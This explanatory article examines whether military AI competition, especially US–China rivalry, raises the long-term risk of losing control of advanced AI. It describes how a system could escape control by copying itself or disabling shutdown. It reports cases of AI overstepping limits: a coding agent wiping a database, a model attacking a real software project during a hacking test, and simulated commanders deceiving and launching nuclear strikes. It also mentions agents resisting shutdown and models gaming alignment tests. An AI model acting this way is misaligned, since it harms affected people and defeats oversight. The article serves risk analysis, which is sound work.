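# Military AI Competition and the Long-Term Risk of Losing Control of Advanced AI

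## Loss of control and the military use of frontier AI models

Military AI competition is rivalry between states to develop or deploy artificial intelligence for military or intelligence advantage. It now involves the private companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because armed forces buy those models for work such as intelligence analysis and logistics. Meanwhile, some AI researchers and heads of those companies have come to regard the loss of human control over advanced AI as an urgent danger. Experts disagree about whether the competition increases that danger over the coming decades. Some expect rivals to cut corners on safety. Others think that a lead for the more careful side, or a fear shared by all sides, would encourage caution, and still others doubt that a race is under way.

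Part of the disagreement is about what terms mean. Writers have used "loss of control" to mean both a program ignoring an instruction and human extinction, and "military AI" to mean both a drone's camera software and a national effort to build data centres.

### What loss of control means

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against the will of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot correct or stop the systems. Both conditions are necessary. If a system misbehaves and the people responsible switch it off, the system has failed but they still control it. A system that does what everyone wants but that nobody could switch off does not yet meet the definition either, although the people responsible for it are in a precarious position.

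In the sudden form of loss of control, the system stops doing what its operators want and evades correction at about the same time. It might copy itself to computers they cannot reach, disable the shutdown mechanism, or hide what it is doing until it is too late to respond. In the gradual form, people lose the ability to correct the system before it departs from their wishes. They hand over decisions one at a time, each for a decent reason, and let the skills, staff and older equipment for making those decisions lapse. Nothing looks wrong for years because the system does what people want, but once it stops doing so, nobody can take the decisions back. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February 2026 report from the Institute for Security and Technology, treats the gradual form as more likely, with models gaining influence across social, economic and decision-making domains.

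The word "cannot" is ambiguous here. A general staff can nearly always shut a system down, but it has no realistic option to do so if that would mean losing a war. A workable test is whether the responsible people could correct the system in the time available, with consequences they could accept. By this test, control is a matter of degree, and pressure from an enemy can reduce it even if the system does not change.

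There is no generally accepted definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use and found that even the two developed with the broadest consultation conflict. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of scientists, reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". In 2025, for example, a coding system wiped a company's production database after its user had explicitly told it not to change anything. This arguably meets the Code's definition, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but it does not meet the report's, because control was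 easy to regain. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still, covering any system that operates beyond its intended scope.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control rather than one threshold. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and costly, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. To find the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in extinction; the others included engineered pandemics, failures of critical infrastructure and a large war. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control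 at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, an inflation-adjusted figure that the US government has used to mark a national-level cyberattack.

The scheme is useful for distinguishing a wiped database from a catastrophe, but it has two weaknesses for this subject. Stix and colleagues plot the 12 scenarios by severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but they used the same dollar estimate for both, so the graph cannot show a loss that is mild but permanent. They also excluded human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. Both choices make it harder to see gradual loss of control, such as an army slowly becoming dependent on software.

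### Four cases

Suppose that a drone's recognition software mistakes a civilian lorry for a missile launcher, and the drone fires. The drone has acted against its operators' will, but they can still recall it, ground the fleet and change the software. They have therefore kept control, and the event is an accident, possibly a terrible one. They cannot recall the munition once it is fired, but that is also true of an artillery shell. It would be a loss of control if a thousand such drones went on choosing targets after a recall order, say because jamming had cut the link. The drones would then be acting against their operators' will, and the operators would be unable to stop them until the batteries ran out.

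A general could use a perfectly obedient AI to run the surveillance, drones and propaganda of a coup. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this kind of case misuse, because the AI may work exactly as its designers intended and the harm comes from what a person wants. This differs from losing control of the AI, even if the AI acts against the will of the lawful government responsible for it, because a human still directs it and the remedies are different. Making an AI follow its user's orders more faithfully reduces the risk of losing control of it, but may also make coups easier by reducing the need for soldiers, who can refuse to take part.

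An AI agent, a program that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks, may resist being shut down. A failed attempt reveals something alarming about the agent but leaves its developers in control. If the agent succeeds, for instance by running copies of itself on machines that nobody can trace, the developers have suddenly lost control of it.

The hardest case is a command staff whose AI ranks targets, allocates fuel and drafts orders, and does all of it well. After ten years, no serving officer has done this work by hand, and the older communications network has been scrapped. The AI has not yet acted against anyone's will, but the staff is already in what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once some trigger occurs. The staff loses control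 when the system's recommendations depart from what the commanders want and they have no working alternative. The commanders may never notice the departure, because judging the recommendations is one of the skills the staff has lost.

On a plain reading, the published definitions would sort these cases differently:

| Case | EU Code of Practice | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | International AI Safety Report |
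|---|---|---|---|
| Drone hits the wrong target | Arguable, if a general-purpose model steers it | Yes, if it departed from its instructions | No |
| General seizes power with an obedient AI | No | No | No |
| Agent resists shutdown and fails | Arguable | Yes | No |
| Agent resists shutdown and escapes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if no clear path back remains |
| Staff cannot work without its AI | Arguable, if it cannot shut the system down | No, while the AI follows instructions | No, while the AI stays under direction |

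Military use of the term "loss of control" adds further confusion. Stix and colleagues point out that in US defence documents it can mean an adversary gaining control of a nuclear or autonomous weapon, the loss or theft of information, or a pilot's mishaps and near misses in air combat. Officers and AI researchers can therefore agree that loss of control is unacceptable while thinking of different events.

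### Why a system might act against its operators' will

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. A "goal" here is what the system's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not the system is conscious. Misalignment can arise because developers train large models by rewarding results, and a reward can favour behaviour that nobody wanted. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them.

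In a hacking exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. According to the institute's investigation, published in October 2026, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real and unrelated person, the rate of attack did not fall.

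This was misalignment, because the testers had wanted the data only from the simulated network. It was not loss of control in the strict sense, because the institute could still rerun the scenario, study the model and change its practice. It no longer leaves internet access on by default in such tests. The testers had switched on the internet connection, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. A military cyber unit would probably want much the same set-up.

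Loss of control could also result from what Stix and colleagues call "pure malfunctions", failures that involve no mismatch of goals. They argue that these would still happen occasionally even if researchers solved alignment completely. Because economic and strategic incentives also push AI into higher-stakes work, they conclude that society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat eventually. The argument is theoretical, and they attach no probability to it. Its weak point is the word "eventually", because a risk that shrinks fast enough may never materialize. For illustration, a steady risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 26 percent over 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26) and keeps rising toward certainty. If the same risk fell by a tenth each year, the total would stay below 10 percent however long one waited. Competition affects the long-term risk partly by changing how fast the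 annual risk declines.

### Frontier models and the security dilemma

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in existence at a given time. Unlike software built for a single job, the same model can summarise intercepted messages, plan a supply route and search computer code for weaknesses. A model that an army installs this year may fall behind the frontier within months, so an army that wants the best has to keep replacing its systems and test each new one.

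The generality of these models contributes to the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950 for a situation in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so that they respond in kind. Robert Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the problem is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when outsiders cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Frontier models make that distinction hard to draw. A model that finds flaws in a state's own power grid so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in a neighbour's grid, and the neighbour, seeing only a data centre, has to guess which use is intended.

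In a security dilemma, two governments that each want only to be safe can end up with larger programmes and less trust than either would have chosen. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that arms control has removed some of the weapons that set off such dilemmas, but they expect arms control to be harder for AI. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies drive AI, and AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

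### Three things called "military AI"

Narrow AI systems in weapons do one job, such as steering a missile or recognising a vehicle. One example is Bullfrog, an autonomous weapon that the US Marine Corps chose in July 2026 to defend against drones. Such systems can kill the wrong people, and opposing systems could react to each other faster than officers can follow. But they cannot plan, persuade their operators or copy themselves to another computer, so any loss of control would usually be short and local. Their larger effect may be indirect, because officers who grow used to machines choosing targets may let them make other decisions too.

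General-purpose models for intelligence, planning and cyber operations raise the issue more directly, because they have the wide abilities that a sudden loss of control requires and do the kind of work through which a gradual one develops. Stix and colleagues recommend looking at three things that people can control regardless of how the model works internally, namely the deployment context (the task and its surroundings), the affordances (the tools and connections through which the system can affect the world) and the permissions (what it may do without asking). They list the military among the high-stakes contexts. An agent that breaks into foreign networks has far more affordances and permissions than a model that summarises documents for an analyst.

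Fujimoto and Benz describe work by Xu and colleagues (2025), who placed 12 language models in command roles in simulated crises. Some of the models took catastrophic actions and deceived without being instructed to, and some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's command. Better reasoning ability did not eliminate these behaviors. These were simulations with models that are now well behind the frontier, and no army has given a language model the ability to launch nuclear weapons. The results do show, however, that an order from a superior does not by itself reliably restrain a model.

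A government may back frontier AI development because it regards leadership in AI as a matter of national security. It may supply money, land, electricity or chips, restrict a rival's access to chips, or press companies to move faster. These measures involve no weapons, but they affect the risk of losing control by influencing how soon very capable models arrive and how carefully developers have tested them by then. A civilian laboratory under such pressure could lose control of a model that the military has never used. Most of the public debate on military AI is about autonomous weapons, and those arguments hardly address this possibility.

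### Adoption so far

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that each contract was worth up to $200 million. The companies were to help develop "agentic AI workflows", in which models carry out chains of tasks instead of answering single questions. The office did not specify the missions, though the department had named intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection as areas of interest. Until then the military services had used generative AI unevenly, for tasks such as technical support and finding files. The award to xAI came shortly after an update led its chatbot, Grok, to produce racist and antisemitic comments. Anthropic and the Pentagon later had a dispute over the limits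 that a company may set on military use.

Maven, a system from the data-analysis company Palantir, combines information from many sensors to help staff find and choose targets. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that it had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war on Iran. According to The Next Web in June 2026, Maven was running Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude at the time, so the line between general-purpose models and targeting systems had already blurred.

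The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its work on drones. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo of 30 November set a target for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an older plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services, relies on AI to sort incoming information and speed up decisions. Fujimoto and Benz note that one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. They also note that the US Government Accountability Office recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon develop a framework for measuring the programme's progress, which suggests that use in the field lags behind official plans.

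There is much less public evidence about China. The defence news outlet C4ISRNet reported in July 2026 that Chinese military researchers had used leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence purposes. This shows interest and some dependence on American models, but not what the People's Liberation Army has put into service. Research papers are a poor guide to what any country's military has fielded. The difference in public evidence matters for the security dilemma because planners who cannot see what a rival has fielded tend to assume the worst.

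### How large the risk is now

The most detailed public estimates come from Anthropic's assessments of its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic published a much longer assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026). A security blogger's commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low".

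Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities that they could exercise covertly, and that the misalignment it knows about should do little expected harm. It considers severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour and has escaped notice very unlikely, and it argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. Anthropic also says that it could be wrong because the models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and may change suddenly in their capabilities or tendencies with scale.

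The independent evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues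 say that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Their reason for the low rating matters more here than the rating itself. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not yet capable enough, the rating becomes less reassuring with each advance, and the competition is meant to produce advances. Those advances may come quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined the danger that AI takes over the work of improving AI. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

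These ratings also do not carry over easily to armed forces. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Military networks have different permissions and adversaries, and fewer outsiders may inspect their logs. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is "nascent" and that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a period of months. Companies report results on alignment tests, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk among the problems that still need research. A "low" rating is thus a reasonable best guess for one company's models in the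 middle of 2026, but it provides little evidence about the risk in the 2030s.

### Four routes from competition to loss of control

Competition could make loss of control more likely, because a developer or government that fears falling behind may devote less money, computing power, staff and time to making AI systems controllable, testing them and monitoring them. Misaligned models would then be more likely to reach users undetected. How far safety efforts fall depends on whether they slow a developer down, and on whether the side that skips them expects to suffer the consequences of an accident.

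Militaries could also lose control by delegating decisions to AI models, even if the models are well made. A staff that takes hours to make a decision is at a disadvantage against an enemy that takes minutes, and the obvious remedy is to let the models make more decisions with less human approval. Commanders' strong interest in weapons that obey them should limit this delegation, but it is poor protection against a dependence that builds up over ten years.

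Competition could also weaken outside limits on military use, such as company contract terms, legislative scrutiny and independent testing. A government that regards a frontier model as a strategic asset has reasons to keep it secret and to resent a supplier's veto over its use. But it can also require tests that a company would rather skip, so state involvement does not necessarily reduce oversight.

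Finally, rivalry could make cooperation harder. States might benefit from shared limits on dangerous development, or from warning each other when an AI system escapes its operators, but they must first trust each other to keep their word and not exploit the warning. If a government discovered that an AI system had escaped the control of its own cyber command, it might have only hours to decide whether to tell the rival whose networks the system was built to attack.

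## Whether the United States and China are in an AI arms race

Each of these routes starts from rivalry, and for frontier models the most important rivalry is between the United States and China. American politicians routinely call it a race, and often an arms race. An arms race is a rapid build-up in which each side's effort responds mainly to the other's, so the term is narrower than "competition". If two navies grow simply because both countries are getting richer, they are not in an arms race. The distinction matters because reassurance can slow a rival that is arming out of fear, but will do little to slow one that is building for its own reasons.

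### Tests for an arms race

The core of the definition of an arms race is that each side does more than it otherwise would because of what the other is doing. One way to test this is to ask what would happen to one side's programme if the other's stopped. The competition must also have a military purpose, which distinguishes it from a contest for customers. It must be accelerating, because two states that replace old equipment at a steady rate are only maintaining their forces. Finally, the sides must share a goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, made this point in a passage that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025): "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win."

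The word "race" is often used for three different contests, and whether the United States and China are in a race depends on which one is meant. The two armed forces compete for military applications of AI. American and Chinese companies compete for customers and prestige. The two governments may also be competing to build superintelligence first. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI.

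### Military applications and commercial products

American officials have long presented military AI as an answer to China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Defence Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions in 2019 when he urged technology companies to work with the military. The Pentagon's request for AI funding then rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

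Adoption has since become much faster. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) cites an official who said the Pentagon had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Critical tests were also under way to determine whether Anthropic's Mythos model could break into highly protected foreign networks. A recently departed senior official said giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

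China's military modernisation also suggests an arms race. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030 and called for closer integration of civilian and military work. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. Elsa Kania, in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), traced much of the Chinese military's early thinking about AI to its close study of American programmes, as one would expect if the two countries were reacting to each other. American officials also blame Chinese state hackers for Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two campaigns against American infrastructure and communications networks, and fear that better AI models would make such campaigns more effective.

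The label "arms race" therefore fits military applications of AI reasonably well, and cyber operations best. But spending is still modest. The Pentagon's total AI budget request for 2024 was about a seventh of the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. The Chinese government publishes no comparable figure.

The commercial contest is accelerating much faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But most of this growth would probably continue even if every Chinese laboratory closed, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competing with one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the actual race to AGI is mainly among companies headquartered in the United States.

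Chinese companies compete in the same market, and some of their supporters follow it as a national contest. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the commentator 佘 (2026) laments two quiet months in which American companies took turns at the top of the rankings. He greets Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, by writing "China is back" in English. But national pride is different from a military purpose, and Moonshot soon published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and modify it. A government that expected the model to decide a war would hardly have allowed that.

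### The case that a race to superintelligence is under way

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Politicians of both parties have spoken in similar terms. Aides to President Biden told reporters privately that they calculated every move to keep China from winning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". In July 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. In 2026 the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, said it would not be misplaced to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

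The United States has also backed its words with policy. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes a strategy with an offensive half, helping American companies pursue AGI, and a defensive half, slowing China down with sweeping export controls from October 2022. China responded in 2023 with export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the result a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China may look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. The two countries are reacting to each other, but mostly by restricting each other's supplies rather than by enlarging their own programmes.

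The theoretical argument for a race depends on decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. If AI systems began to improve AI, progress might become so fast that a lead of a few months would be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually recognise the importance of AGI and make an all-out effort to compete for it. On this view, the United States has to build its lead before China starts a crash programme, so the present lack of one offers little reassurance.

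However, American officials disagree about what they are racing towards. Several of Trump's advisers reject the idea that AGI is close; one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called that idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, another adviser, said that winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". He gave this goal, which is about market share, as his reason for letting Chinese companies buy American chips. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the dismay of Washington's security experts when the administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China around the time it published its plan for winning the race.

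### The case against

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the United States and China are probably not yet racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking a race. It argues that such a race would pose three dangers.

The United States might lose, since at most one side can win and nothing guarantees which.

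A race might also lead to war. It would encourage both sides to automate nuclear decisions and leave them less time to think in a crisis. It would also make the balance of power harder to judge, so that two governments could each go to war expecting to win. Fear of a sudden shift in power might tempt one side to strike early, even if the fear were unfounded. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which adds another possible cause of violence to the existing dispute over the island.

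The last danger is that people lose control of superintelligence altogether. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to reduce safety work and make secrecy more attractive. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

The argument for restraint cites the danger of losing, which is also the usual reason for racing. If Chinese leaders were going to pursue superintelligence whatever Washington did, American restraint would make an American defeat more likely. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, had already denied that a race was under way.

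Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese leaders do not talk or act, at least in public, as though they are trying to reach superintelligence first. The American government has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. The chip sales are the weakest evidence against an arms race, because Nvidia lobbied for them, and a government can want to win a race while giving in to a company that profits from supplying the other side.

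*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, studies who promoted the idea of a race. One of the four recounts the history in *Transformer*. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up; one official later decided that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

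The same companies disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic has asked for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. They cite the race to support opposite policies, which is good evidence that the story is convenient for them. But a company can profit from a true warning, so the claim about China has to be judged on evidence about China. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the organisations whose grants the article connects with the Biden administration's thinking.

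### Chinese documents and spending

The AI+ Initiative, the Chinese government's most comprehensive statement of AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry to raise economic growth and cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, includes a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", a cautious phrase that favours no particular method. Officials at the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning body, have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so even the documents that use it may not be referring to human-level machines.

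China also appears to trail the United States in AI funding and computing power. Zhipu AI, one of the better-known Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, which is less than a sixth of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The Chinese government has also made no concerted attempt to gather the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to reach AGI by the American method would need to do.

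This is not proof, because low spending can reflect a lack of chips as easily as a lack of ambition. At a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, as saying "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) of investment in AI, and the government has told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to discuss superintelligence.

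Public documents are also weak evidence of secret plans. Policy debates in Beijing are closed, so outsiders must infer intentions from official messages and successive drafts of rules, a limit that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* acknowledges. A hidden programme would still need many chips and specialists and a lot of electricity, and it would be hard to conceal if China has only a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Rendall and colleagues' claim therefore holds up as a description of the government's present priorities, but it is much weaker as a forecast. Chinese companies are already trying to build AGI for commercial reasons, and the government could decide to back them within one planning cycle, or sooner if it were frightened.

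Some Chinese officials may already be uneasy. According to ChinaTechNews, they have privately discussed forms of arms control for AI. Evan Medeiros, a former US National Security Council official, thinks they see a capability gap that may favour the Americans, and he finds them more willing to discuss AI than nuclear weapons or missile defence. A government that expected to win would have less reason to want limits, though one that was behind might also want them to help it catch up.

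### How far Chinese models trail

Most public estimates compare open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with the best closed models, which are American. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368.

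The same method had given a lag of only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By this measure, the lag grows by a day each day until the next strong open release, so any single figure depends heavily on the date of measurement.

The average lag is a steadier measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, puts it at four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. The lag is longer in cyber operations. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch analysis from October, names the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as the best open model and finds that closed models had reached its level six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a cyber gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI has since tested Kimi on three new simulated networks,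 and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well as a closed model that Anthropic had released in June.

None of these quite measures the gap between the two countries. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and American companies do have stronger models that they have not released. A Chinese company could hold back its best model too. Benchmark scores also don't measure how quickly an army puts a model to use. American experts told ChinaTechNews that China was perhaps six months behind in models but probably years behind in making the most advanced chips.

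The narrower the gap, the larger the share of its lead the leader gives up by being cautious. A company that delayed a model by two months for extra tests would lose two-thirds of a three-month lead, but only a sixth of a twelve-month one. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development in 2026, opponents inside and outside the administration answered, "What about China?" Aschenbrenner had argued that a healthy American lead would help safety because the leader could use part of it to work on alignment when the danger was greatest, but a three-month lead would leave little time for that.

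The follower's incentives are less clear. Being close to first place makes a final push tempting. But a company that can match the leader within months, and at a much lower cost, can wait to see which methods work and has less need to gamble on untested ones. A narrow gap also makes lasting dominance less likely for either side, unless AI starts to improve itself so fast that a three-month lead amounts to several years of progress. People who expect this see a close race as an emergency, while people who doubt it see an ordinary technology market with two strong suppliers. Formal models can be used to study how racers trade safety against speed under these conditions.

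### The missile gap

A false belief about a rival can set off an unjustified build-up. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about how many missiles his factories could make. American intelligence soon estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Air force officers, journalists and Democratic politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In fact, the United States was ahead in missiles. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was probably lower.

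By then Kennedy had already sped up production of the submarine-launched Polaris and the land-based Minuteman, and the United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, conceded in a 1967 speech that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. American fear of a missile race had helped to start one. Soviet leaders, who had barely been competing at first, responded with their own build-up, and by 1970 they had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the Americans did.

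The mistaken belief was enough to start the American build-up, but other forces kept it going. Kennedy's administration kept building missiles after it knew the gap was imaginary, partly because Congress and the air force, which had produced some of the most alarming estimates, wanted more of them. Rendall and colleagues see the same pattern in AI, where much of the lobbying about China comes from companies with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies.

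A similar mistake about AI would be harder to correct. Satellite photographs of launch sites settled the question of Soviet missiles in about four years, but a photograph of a data centre does not show what its computers are used for. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and even developers' own measurements of what a model can do are imprecise.

There is some evidence that American talk of an AI race is already affecting Chinese debates. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, whose first line is that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark does not show that Chinese policy changed,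 but it illustrates the concern of British experts in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, who warn that the idea of an arms race can become self-fulfilling whether or not it is accurate.

Official language in Washington has since become even easier to misread. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 directing the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. A Chinese analyst who searches American government documents for superintelligence programmes may now find the term used by every department, even for ordinary products such as chatbots.

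## How competition reduces effort on safety

Formal models of racing start from the safety tax, which is the speed or capability a developer gives up by taking a precaution. Testing a model for hidden misbehaviour uses computers that could be training the next one, and a rival may release first while a developer waits a month for an outside reviewer. If precautions caused no such loss, a race would give developers no reason to skip them. Competition makes the loss matter more. A laboratory without rivals loses a month's revenue by waiting a month, but one with a rival three weeks behind may lose first place.

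The physicists of the Manhattan Project also had to choose between speed and safety. Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to delay so the team could do more calculations and tests. The team found the danger improbable and continued, though Teller and others worried until the first test was over. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the preference for speed partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress.

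### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between speed and safety as a simple game in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. A team can get ahead by being more capable or less careful.

- There are n teams.
- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. Every value in that range is equally likely, and one team's draw does not affect another's.
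- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
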